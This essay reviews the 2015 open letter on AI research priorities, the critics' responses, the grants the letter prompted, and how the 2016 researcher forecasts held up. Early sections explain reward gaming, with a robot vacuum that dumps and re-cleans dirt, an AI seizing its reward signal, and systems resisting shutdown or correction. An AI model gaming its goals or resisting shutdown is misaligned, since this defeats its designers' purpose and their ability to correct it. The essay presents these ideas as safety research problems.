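A system can pass verification and still do the wrong thing. This is the problem of validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", so it gives no protection when φ is false in the real world or when ψ is a bad description of what people want. The paper's example of a bad requirement comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps the dirt onto the floor and cleans it up again, for ever. The goal should have been a clean floor. No proof could have caught the mistake, because the robot satisfies the requirement and the mathematics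 doesn't include what the designer really wanted.

In the long term, the same mistake could do far more harm, and writing better requirements may not be enough to prevent it. No one can express even a literal version of the law as a goal for a machine, and such a goal would work badly anyway, because laws rely on people to apply them with common sense. One possible solution is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants by watching what they do. A capable system that learns from rewards might also find a way to control the reward signal directly instead of doing the task.

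Security research aims to stop outsiders from manipulating AI systems. For very capable systems, the paper proposes "containers", closed environments where people could study a system before they trust its behaviour. It might be easier to design a system and its container together than to build a container that could hold any system.

Control is about what people can do after they have switched a system on: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" In 2015 this mostly meant problems such as how a self-driving car hands over to its driver. The long-term problem is that a system might resist being switched off, as Bostrom had warned. Soares and his colleagues at MIRI call a system "corrigible" if it doesn't resist shutdown or changes to its goals, and they were trying to design goals that would make a system corrigible.

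The case that such research can succeed is much stronger for the near-term half, because engineers had verified real software and economists knew how to study wages. For the long-term half, Russell and his co-authors came no closer to estimating r than writing that inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach" and that work on corrigibility "appears tractable and useful".

### What the critics accepted

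Hardly any of the well-known critics disputed the consensus sentence. Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, wrote that AI had made "tremendous progress" and was already helping hundreds of millions of people (Ng, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*). Brooks saw "undeniable progress" and expected robots to become abundant in homes, farms and hospitals. Yann LeCun, who signed the letter, told an interviewer that technology was advancing "at an accelerating pace", though he saw no reason to worry yet about risks that still belonged to science fiction.

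Supporters and sceptics also cited AI researchers by name. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) contrasted the views of working researchers such as Etzioni with the fears of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed researchers who took the danger seriously, including David McAllester, who had led the AAAI panel's sceptical subgroup. Bloggers picked the names on both lists, so neither measures opinion in the field.

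Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who signed the letter and whose work on containers the priorities paper cites, later studied the critics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares their doubts with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. That approach risks treating disagreement as something to be cured, even though the objections of 2015–16 challenged different premises and some were better than others.

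### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made the best-known objection early in 2015, in an interview published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise and overcrowd Mars in a few hundred years, he said, but it was "not productive to work on that right now".

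In the interview, Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, although people often quote him as if he had called the danger imaginary. He objected that this was so far away that he did not know "how to productively work on that". In the formula's terms, he accepted that p might eventually be substantial but thought r was close to zero for anyone working in 2015.

Ng gave reasons for thinking human-level AI was remote. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel texts in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. He argued that human learning must therefore work very differently, and that AI would need significantly different ideas. Almost all the economic value of deep learning also came from training on labelled examples, which are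 in limited supply. These were fair points about the systems of the time. But Ng also wrote in his article that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come, which is hard to reconcile with expecting human-level AI to take centuries.

Russell replied in 2019 that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were spending heavily to make AI more capable. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

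Russell was right that the distance of human-level AI alone doesn't justify delaying safety research. If the research takes thirty years and clear signs of human-level AI appear ten years before it arrives, people who wait for the signs will finish twenty years too late. Waiting is safe only if the warning time is longer than the research time, and nobody knew how long either would be.

The asteroid is a weak example, though, because astronomers would know its path, its date and roughly what they had to deflect. Ng objected that AI researchers knew nothing comparable, and that thirty years of work on the wrong kind of machine might not count towards the thirty years required. The research agenda is a better answer to Ng. A vacuum cleaner that games its instructions is simple enough to build, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark proposed experiments on simple systems that seek resources or resist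 interference. Researchers could do such experiments in 2015 without knowing what human-level AI would look like, though they could not be sure that the results would apply to it.

Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, shared much of Ng's view of the technology but still supported the research. In a January 2016 interview, MIT Technology Review noted that the direst warnings sounded overblown to many AI developers, and asked him whether it was still important to think now about the eventual consequences. Bengio answered "Absolutely", according to the extract in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks*, a discussion on LessWrong.

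### Whether a dangerous machine has to be malicious

Brooks argued that an evil AI would need intentions of its own and a deep enough understanding of people to outwit them, and that no machine had either. He used his own company's vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, as evidence. When its acoustic sensor picks up dirt rattling in the air flow, the robot circles over the spot until the noise dies down. It does not know that the dirt comes from people, or that people exist, and it treats anyone it runs into as another obstacle.

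The vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook doesn't know that people exist either, but it still defeats its owner's purpose. Brooks was arguing against the fear of malevolent machines, while the priorities paper is about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal. His argument does show that the robots of 2014 could do little damage, since a machine that understands so little about the world is easy to stop.

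Brooks's more relevant argument, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), is that people see a machine perform one task well and assume that it has the wider competence a person would need for that task. He compared this to seeing more efficient car engines and deciding that warp drives were just around the corner. He accepted that deep learning could label photographs far better than researchers would have predicted five years earlier. But a network that can label a picture of a baby with a toy has no model of how a baby's body fits together. It might apply the same label to a collage of body parts, and it could not guide a robot in holding the baby's bottle.

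This is a strong reason not to infer general intelligence from falling error rates, or to treat the consensus sentence as evidence that human-level AI is near. It doesn't weaken the long-term argument, which needs only a small probability of human-level AI. Brooks recalled that many researchers had been sure that backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, had no future, and that they had been wrong.

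Russell quotes LeCun as saying that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation and no jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them". Russell answered that a machine doesn't need emotions to avoid being switched off, only a goal that it couldn't reach if it were off. His argument applies to systems that plan ahead in pursuit of a fixed goal. It doesn't apply to a program that labels photographs, which makes no plans, and most commercial AI in 2015 was of that sort.

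Other critics concentrated on the intelligence explosion. Michael Littman of Brown University responded to the headlines about the letter by calling enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" (Littman (2015), in *Rise of the Machines*). Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, reports that Littman tested the idea of runaway intelligence against the limits of computer hardware and the difficulty of the computational problems involved, much as Dietterich and Horvitz did later that year. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, said that superintelligence would not come "suddenly or by accident" (Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*). George had also signed the letter and commented on a draft of the priorities paper. These positions are consistent, because the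 slow arrival of superintelligence would give researchers more time to work on it but would not make that work unnecessary.

### Jobs and other present harms

Ng also thought that talk of killer robots drew attention away from real problems. In March 2016 he told a conference that robots using AI would take people's jobs, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). A year later he complained that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the much more serious issue of job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). He believed policymakers were already misallocating resources "to address a phantom", though he gave no example.

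Ng's criticism doesn't apply to the letter, because the signatories had already asked for the research he wanted. The effect of automation on jobs is the first subject in the priorities paper. His criticism is fairer to make of the publicity, since newspapers reported Hawking's and Musk's fears and seldom mentioned labour economics.

The objection still matters for the long-term half of the agenda. Money and skilled people devoted to one problem are unavailable for others, so c should include the good they could have done elsewhere. In 2015 that loss was small. Musk's $10 million was about 2% of what Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind a year earlier, and the grants it funded covered near-term questions too. Public attention may be scarcer than money, but it isn't clear that long-term and near-term risks compete for it. Someone who becomes interested in AI because of a frightening headline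 may go on to read about unemployment. Neither Ng nor his opponents had evidence about whether concern over long-term risks draws more attention away from near-term ones than it brings to them.

### The charge of being "anti-AI"

Less than three weeks after the letter appeared, Polhemus recommended open discussion to counter an "anti-AI" movement, in a notice for Brown University's computer science department. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark defended their agenda against the same label. Etzioni compared the fear of killer robots to the fear felt by weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms at the start of the industrial age.

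The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Robert Atkinson's think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award for 2015 to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. They won 27% of a month-long public vote against nine other nominees, including advocates of a ban on "killer robots" and states that limited automatic number-plate readers. The announcement, ITIF (2016), named Musk and Hawking but not the letter. Atkinson conceded that neither man was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone had invested more in AI than Musk, including in research to make it safe. He complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would frighten policymakers and the public into supporting less AI research. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the exercise "dumb" and argued that not all innovation is good.

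Atkinson, the man behind the award, objected to the alarm and worried about the effect of the publicity around the letter, but he accepted its conclusion. At an ITIF debate with Russell and Soares in mid-2015, he had agreed that people should already be working on safety precautions for future AI. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the speakers' estimates of when machines would reach superhuman intelligence ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they generally supported research to make machines perform as designed.

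In reply to the charge, Russell and Allan Dafoe pointed out that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study how a reactor might melt down of ignoring cheap electricity. Russell later used nuclear power to argue that people lose a technology's benefits if its makers don't control its risks. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the world added new nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate, and several countries decided to give up nuclear power after Fukushima.

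That is a good answer to anyone who thinks safety research is hostile to AI, but it doesn't fully answer Atkinson, who was worried about fear, because fear of radiation also helped hold nuclear power back. The example supports both doing the research and describing the danger carefully. The letter's use of the word "pitfalls" was roughly an attempt to do both.

The 2015 signatories asked for more AI research and did not ask anyone to slow down. In 2023, the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. LeCun, who had signed in 2015 alongside many of the pause's supporters, said the proposal smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

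## What did the letter lead to?

The signatories of the 2015 letter asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and within six months 37 teams had won grants to do it. Two more open letters, a symposium and several research institutes had followed by the end of 2016. The grants resulted directly from the letter, but its connection with most of the rest is harder to establish.

### From signatures to grants

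Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for the research on 15 January 2015, four days after the letter came out, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015). Writing for the institute, Kumar (2015) quotes Musk's reason in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Kumar adds that the researchers' "widespread agreement" moved Musk to pay for the programme.

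Musk already thought AI was dangerous, so the researchers' agreement may have persuaded him mainly that respected people would take up the work. Conn places Musk's announcement at the end of the San Juan meeting. If that is right, Musk decided before the public could sign anything, and the "widespread agreement" was among about 80 people.

The Future of Life Institute invited applications on 22 January, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. Its call, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), begins by citing the letter, in which a "large international group of leading AI researchers" had argued that AI's success made it "important and timely" to study how to make it robust and beneficial. The institute relied on the signatories' agreement that this research was worth doing, for which the signatures are fairly good evidence. It did not repeat the consensus sentence or rely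 on any agreement about the pace of progress.

The call also went well beyond the letter's mild wording. The institute wrote that human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in history and "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". It gave priority to research on keeping AI beneficial even if AI greatly surpassed its current abilities. Near-term projects could qualify if they were likely first steps towards that goal. These priorities might have surprised a researcher who had signed the letter because of self-driving cars or unemployment.

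The institute wanted to pay for work that would "otherwise go unperformed" because it was too speculative, long-term or uncommercial for companies and government agencies. This was one of the premises the signatories had left out of their argument. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which its author later updated to welcome the letter, supports the premise. MIRI, the main source of money for general research on preventing harm from AI, depended mostly on donations, and the book's author lived on a pension.

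The institute had planned to give away about $6 million in the first round, but nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project set up by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 after its staff read the applications and concluded that there were more good proposals than the institute could afford. They called the grant "early-stage field-building". The competition was the first to offer mainstream academics money for AI safety research, and the staff feared that talented people who were rejected would lose interest in the subject. They acknowledged that the research might not be useful.

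### Where the money went

The institute announced the 37 awards on 1 July and put the total at about $7 million. The amounts listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.70 million. Some projects fit under more than one heading, but they divide roughly like this:

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 24 | $3.83 million | 57% |
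| Oxford–Cambridge policy centre | 1 | $1.50 million | 22% |
| Conferences and training | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |
| Law, ethics and weapons | 3 | $0.38 million | 6% |
| Economics and finance | 2 | $0.28 million | 4% |
| Forecasting and strategy | 3 | $0.27 million | 4% |

Only two grants were mainly about the effect of automation on jobs, although the priorities paper begins with that subject. Michael Webb of Stanford received $76,318 to study the transition to an AI economy, and Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a conference on the future of work. Together they received about 2% of the money. Andrew Ng's complaint that job losses were being neglected is a stronger objection to this spending than to the letter.

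The largest grant went to Nick Bostrom for the policy centre. He said it would concentrate "explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Bostrom and at least seven other recipients had signed the letter, including Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich and Bart Selman. These eight received about two-fifths of the money, and more than half of that share went to Bostrom's centre. Some signatories clearly benefited from the funding they had called for, though outside experts reviewed the proposals, and people who care about a subject are the most likely to apply for money to study it.

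Dietterich received $200,000 for a technical project on what he called "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers have not anticipated. Most AI systems of the time chose the action with the best expected result, given the possibilities their designers had thought of. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Dietterich wanted a system to notice when something unexpected was happening, rule out unsafe actions, and then pick the most useful of the rest. If it knew too little, it would ask a person for help. He made robust AI the subject of his presidential address to the AAAI in February 2016.

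Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to work on a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning. Existing methods assumed that people always act in the best way to get what they want. A system based on this assumption would infer that someone who put off writing an essay didn't want to write it. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and limited ability to plan.

The institute also backed researchers who disagreed about method. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 to look for mathematical foundations for well-behaved AI and to build simple models of systems that do not resist correction. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who received $196,650, objected in his summary for the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions, "thus not proving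 much at all". He wanted such machines to make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep only those that worked well in practice.

One of the smallest grants, $49,310 to Katja Grace's AI Impacts, is among the most relevant to the letter. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant and a little money from Oxford would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Grace ran her survey of machine learning researchers during that time, so Musk's gift probably helped produce the first good evidence on whether researchers agreed about the pace of progress.

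Deep learning received little attention. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. Open Philanthropy thought small budgets might partly explain this. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. The grant list gives some support to the worry that researchers would prepare for the wrong kind of AI.

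### What the grants changed

By the spring of 2017, according to the institute, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures measure activity, but Open Philanthropy tried to judge the results in a review that year. Its staff considered four projects especially likely to help the field grow. They found nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants, however, had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These recipients would probably have done similar work anyway. Some of the six policy and strategy projects might have gone ahead too.

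The reviewers had also become more worried about academics who described their work as safety research but carried on with what they were already doing. They had little confidence in their own judgements of individual projects. Even so, their review is a useful check on the premise that the research would not have happened without the programme, because they had put more than a million dollars into the programme themselves and had no motive to find this problem.

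The same review contains the best evidence that the letter influenced public funding. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a connection with an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but had no specific evidence.

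### Two more open letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Economy Open Letter* (2016) dates the economists' letter to 4 June 2015. Over 1,000 people signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates. One of its drafters said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Technology is Good Economic News, Not an Enemy* (2015) that the group wanted new policies because the benefits of the technological surge had been "very uneven".

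In its annual report, the institute writes that Erik Brynjolfsson, who had helped to plan the San Juan meeting, led this effort "inspired by the success of the AI Open Letter" from January. In an email to potential supporters, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2015), Brynjolfsson instead wrote that the group had "met out in Silicon Valley" to discuss how technology was transforming the economy. Both accounts may be true. The economists had their own reasons for concern about wages, and the January letter may have given Brynjolfsson the idea of collecting signatures. He collected signatures again in July 2026 for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

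The autonomous weapons letter, published in late July 2015, called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate without meaningful human control. The institute reported that the success of the January letter had also "prompted" this one, and the people involved clearly connected the two. The weapons letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Heather Roff, a member of one of the groups behind the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had spoken about such weapons in San Juan.

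But the movement for a ban was older than the institute. According to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), the campaign began in early 2013, and governments agreed later that year to discuss the weapons at the United Nations. Toby Walsh, who presented the letter with Russell in Buenos Aires, said they wanted to "help move the UN talks along" (Communications of the ACM, 2015). The talks were the reason for that letter, though the January letter probably gave the organisers useful contacts and practice.

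### The symposium and the new institutes

On 10 December 2015, the NIPS machine learning conference in Montreal held a symposium called "Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning". Conn, Richard Mallah and Viktoriya Krakovna of the institute helped to organise it, and Dietterich gave the opening remarks. This is good evidence that people from the institute brought the subject to one of the field's main conferences. The subject might have come up there anyway, because a group on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning had started in December 2014, a month before the letter.

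The institute sometimes claimed too much credit. Its annual report lists the first International Workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society among the results of its conference, letters and grants, and dates the workshop to spring 2015. But according to Conn's review of the year, the workshop was part of the AAAI conference in January, about two weeks after the letter, so Walsh must have started organising it before the letter existed.

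The evidence that the letter led to new institutions is even weaker. Belfield lists OpenAI (December 2015), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (August 2016) and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (October 2016) among the groups that the AI community set up to understand and shape AI's effects on society. He mentions the San Juan meeting in the same passage but does not argue that it caused them.

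Some of the people involved with the letter also founded AI organisations. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, both early signatories, were among OpenAI's founders. Russell founded the Berkeley centre a year after the institute awarded him $342,727, its largest grant for a research project. The Leverhulme Centre, which is separate from the policy centre that Musk's money paid for, has the loosest connection. It opened not long after the letter, at a university where people had supported the meeting. Founders of organisations like these would probably have signed the letter anyway, so their signatures don't show that it influenced them.

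### Turning point or coincidence?

People close to the events of January 2015 saw them as important. According to Timelines Wiki, Nate Soares later described the San Juan meeting as a turning point, and Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had thought about safety before it. Belfield calls it "a landmark event". Soares's institute received one of the grants, Conn worked for the organisers, and Belfield belongs to the Cambridge centre that supported the meeting.

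Belfield offers an explanation of how a short letter could matter. Political scientists have found that experts are most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain and officials haven't yet settled on a way to describe it. Belfield thinks AI researchers had this advantage in 2015 and used it to make "ethical, safe and beneficial" AI the terms of the debate, which governments later adopted in their national strategies. This is plausible, but many other people were using similar words by the time governments wrote those strategies.

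Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a serious alternative explanation for some of the letter's apparent effects. It came out in July 2014, six months before the letter, and *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) calls it the standard reference on its subject. Musk had publicly recommended it. If the book convinced him, then some of the funding that seems to have resulted from the letter actually resulted from the book, and the letter mainly determined who received it.

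AI's commercial success is another possible cause of the growth in safety research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of AI safety and AI ethics as fields to the mid-2010s, "as AI systems were being adopted in practice". On this account, the growing impact that the signatories forecast would have created demand for safety research even without the letter. This explanation is more convincing for work on cars and medical software than for work on superintelligence, so the letter and its donors probably made more difference to long-term research.

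The grants programme may also have mattered because it brought people into contact. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to the concerns of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned into a technical agenda in 2016. That paper sets out five problems, including "reward hacking", where a system earns its reward without doing what its designers intended. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had helped choose the institute's grants as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Two of his co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had received grants. Open Philanthropy thought the programme might have increased Amodei's involvement in safety but was not confident of this.

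Research on human extinction from AI remained on the margins for years after the letter. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list the priorities paper among five safety agendas, but they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed AI as a threat to humanity's existence at any length. They suggested that researchers preferred to explain such work by its use for smaller problems, and that science fiction had put some academics off the subject. Open Philanthropy had hoped in 2015 to draw in mainstream academics, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built "their own intellectual ecosystem" outside the universities.

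### Who set the agenda

Sociologists have paid more attention to the AI safety community than to the letter. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, describes a community dating from the early 2000s that combines effective altruism, the study of existential risk and concern for the very long-term future. Its members meet in online forums, give one another careers advice, forecast AI progress, write research papers and run prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. For example, a student who reads a forecast on a forum may take a job in AI safety and then write papers for the same forum. The paper attributes much of the community's recent influence to money, especially the large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, before his company went bankrupt.

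Some critics think this money distorted the study of AI. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the researcher Jacob Metcalf described a "funnel" that draws scientists and policy experts into one ideology and leaves less room for other ideas. He said non-profits in the movement were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships alone, as much as Musk's entire gift. The institute has also grown, from a volunteer-run group in 2015 to one with more than 35 full-time staff by 2026.

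Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise how the institute works. They compare its later meetings and statements with the molecular biologists' 1975 Asilomar conference, where invited experts drew up rules for their own technology. The San Juan meeting fits the comparison because the public learned of the agenda only after the invited participants had signed it.

The 2015 grants support part of this criticism. The call for proposals favoured long-term risk, Bostrom's centre received more than a fifth of the money, and eight grants went to effective altruists. But most of the technical grants went to established university researchers for work on subjects such as software verification and probability. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the literature, likewise found a wide range of motives and methods and disputed the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk.

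Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had accepted Bankman-Fried's money as an ordinary grant, without asking about "the ideological project" behind it. She feared that such funding would spread the donors' ideas. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, worried that the 2015 grants would change academics' research too little.

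## Did progress and impact turn out as researchers expected?

AI research kept progressing after January 2015 and its impact on society grew, so the consensus held up. But such a general statement was easy to satisfy, and a better test is whether events matched researchers' more detailed expectations. In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers forecast when AI would gain 32 specific abilities. Many of these forecasts fell within the following decade, which ended in mid-2026, and Grace and colleagues noted at the time that checking them would show how reliable the experts were.

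### The 2016 forecasts, ten years on

Each respondent judged four abilities picked at random, so 24 to 52 people judged each one. As in the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), some gave dates by which the ability would be feasible and the others gave probabilities. According to AI Impacts, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so respondents didn't have to guess what companies would find worth building.

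The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The Putnam competition is a yearly exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, so hard that half the entrants often score close to zero. The median respondent expected a machine to match the best entrants in 35 years, by about 2051. In November 2025, Shao and colleagues at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with a best human score of 90.

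The other mathematical ability was to come up with theorems that the top journals of 2016 would publish, and to prove them "routinely and autonomously". The median forecast for that was 50 years. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case without an outside force, which Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, appeared the same month.

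"Routinely" seems a fair word for this too. Three computer scientists wrote in November 2026 that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas behind their fast algorithm for connecting a network as cheaply as possible. Scott Aaronson reported their result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and wrote in another blog post that month that such use of AI had become standard. It's less clear that machines can come up with the theorems, since people had posed the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems long before. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If only the proving counts, machines reached this milestone about forty years before the median date. Bart Selman was mistaken when he suspected in 2015 that there were "fundamental barriers" to computers becoming great mathematicians.

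Researchers did much better on language. The median respondent expected a program to write a high-school history essay worthy of a high grade within seven years. Almost exactly seven years later, in March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the model had earned the top grade in Advanced Placement US History, an American high-school exam that includes essays. The median respondent also expected it to take seven years for a program to translate as well as a fluent bilingual with no training as a translator. Hassan and colleagues' *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported beating non-professional translators after only two years, but it tested only Chinese-to-English news, while the milestone covers most types of text and most popular languages. Nobody has run a test that broad, though the language models of 2023 and 2024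 probably reached the milestone.

Forecasts about games were right or too cautious. Respondents expected that in three years a program would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) described one that beat leading professionals. They expected a program to outplay professional game testers on every Atari game in ten years, and *Agent57* (Badia et al., 2020) described one that did so on the standard set of 57 games. The forecast for StarCraft II, a real-time war game, is harder to score. The median forecast was five years, and within four DeepMind had a program that ranked above 99.8% of human players. But the milestone was to beat the best players half the time using video of the screen, and DeepMind's program received data directly from the game.

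Researchers were too optimistic about robots. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by about the end of 2021. *π0: A Vision-Language-Action Flow Model for General Robot Control* (October 2024), from the start-up Physical Intelligence, demonstrated a robot that emptied a dryer and folded the clothes, but it didn't match a shop worker's speed. A laboratory focused only on laundry might have done better, and that would count under the survey's definition. But robots "struggle in unstructured environments", according to Stanford HAI's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

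In a separate question about whole occupations, respondents estimated that automating truck driving would take ten years. Aurora Innovation announced in *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas* (2025) that its trucks were carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Later that month, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Freight runs on a Texas motorway fall far short of automating the occupation. Driverless cars have progressed further, after a slow start that the Stanford study's panel acknowledged in 2021. By 2026, Stanford HAI described autonomous vehicles as having reached "mass-scale deployment".

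| Ability | Median wait for a 50% chance | Median year | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 years | 2019 | On time | Brown and Sandholm, July 2019 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 years | 2021 | Late; a slower robot in 2024 | Physical Intelligence, October 2024 |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 7 years | 2023 | Early for Chinese–English news; otherwise probably on time | Hassan and colleagues, March 2018 |
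| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 years | 2023 | On time | OpenAI, March 2023 |
| Outplay professional testers on all Atari games | 10 years | 2026 | Six years early | Badia and colleagues, March 2020 |
| Drive a truck (whole occupation) | 10 years | 2026 | Unmet; driverless freight on one route | Aurora, May 2025 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 years | 2051 | About 25 years early | Shao and colleagues, November 2025 |
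| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 years | 2066 | About 40 years early, if only proving counts | Live Science, September 2026 |

These waits come from the respondents who gave dates. Those who gave probabilities were generally more cautious, as they were about HLMI. For the history essay, they put the chance at 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, which would make GPT-4 thirteen years early. They gave laundry a 55% chance within ten years, which looks less wrong than the other group's even chance within five and a half. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups' answers, which gives 9.6 years for the essay, 8 for translation, 33.8 for the Putnam and 43.4 for theorems. An appendix table in their paper gives North Americans' estimates as 41 years for truck drivers and 20 for surgeons, but the rows were evidently swapped, since the abstract gives 2027 for trucks and 2053 for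 surgeons.

The mathematics forecasts look bad in either framing. Respondents who gave probabilities put the median chance of each ability arriving within ten years at 5%. An event given a 5% chance can happen without the forecast being wrong, and a few unlikely events should be expected among 32 forecasts. But the two mathematical surprises were hardly independent, because both came from language models trained on problems with checkable answers, a method that few respondents are likely to have had in mind in 2016.

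That method also helps explain the pattern in the table. A computer can check a proof or the score of a game, so a program can practise millions of times and learn from its mistakes. For essays and translation, the internet supplied a huge number of human examples. Robots had neither advantage, because each attempt to fold a real shirt takes time and there was no similarly large collection of recorded examples to learn from.

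### Whether "steadily" was the right word

Measurements of AI since 2015 include examples of steady growth, acceleration and jumps. Something that doubles every year grows by a constant percentage, which many people would call steady even though each year's gain is bigger than the last. Progress accelerates in a stronger sense if the doubling time gets shorter. It can also jump to a new level and then continue at its earlier rate.

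Training compute, the computing power companies use to train their models, has come closest to growing at a constant rate. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year*, found that it grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Over fourteen years, even the lower rate multiplies compute by about 270 million. But compute is an input, and steady growth in it doesn't guarantee steady growth in what models can do.

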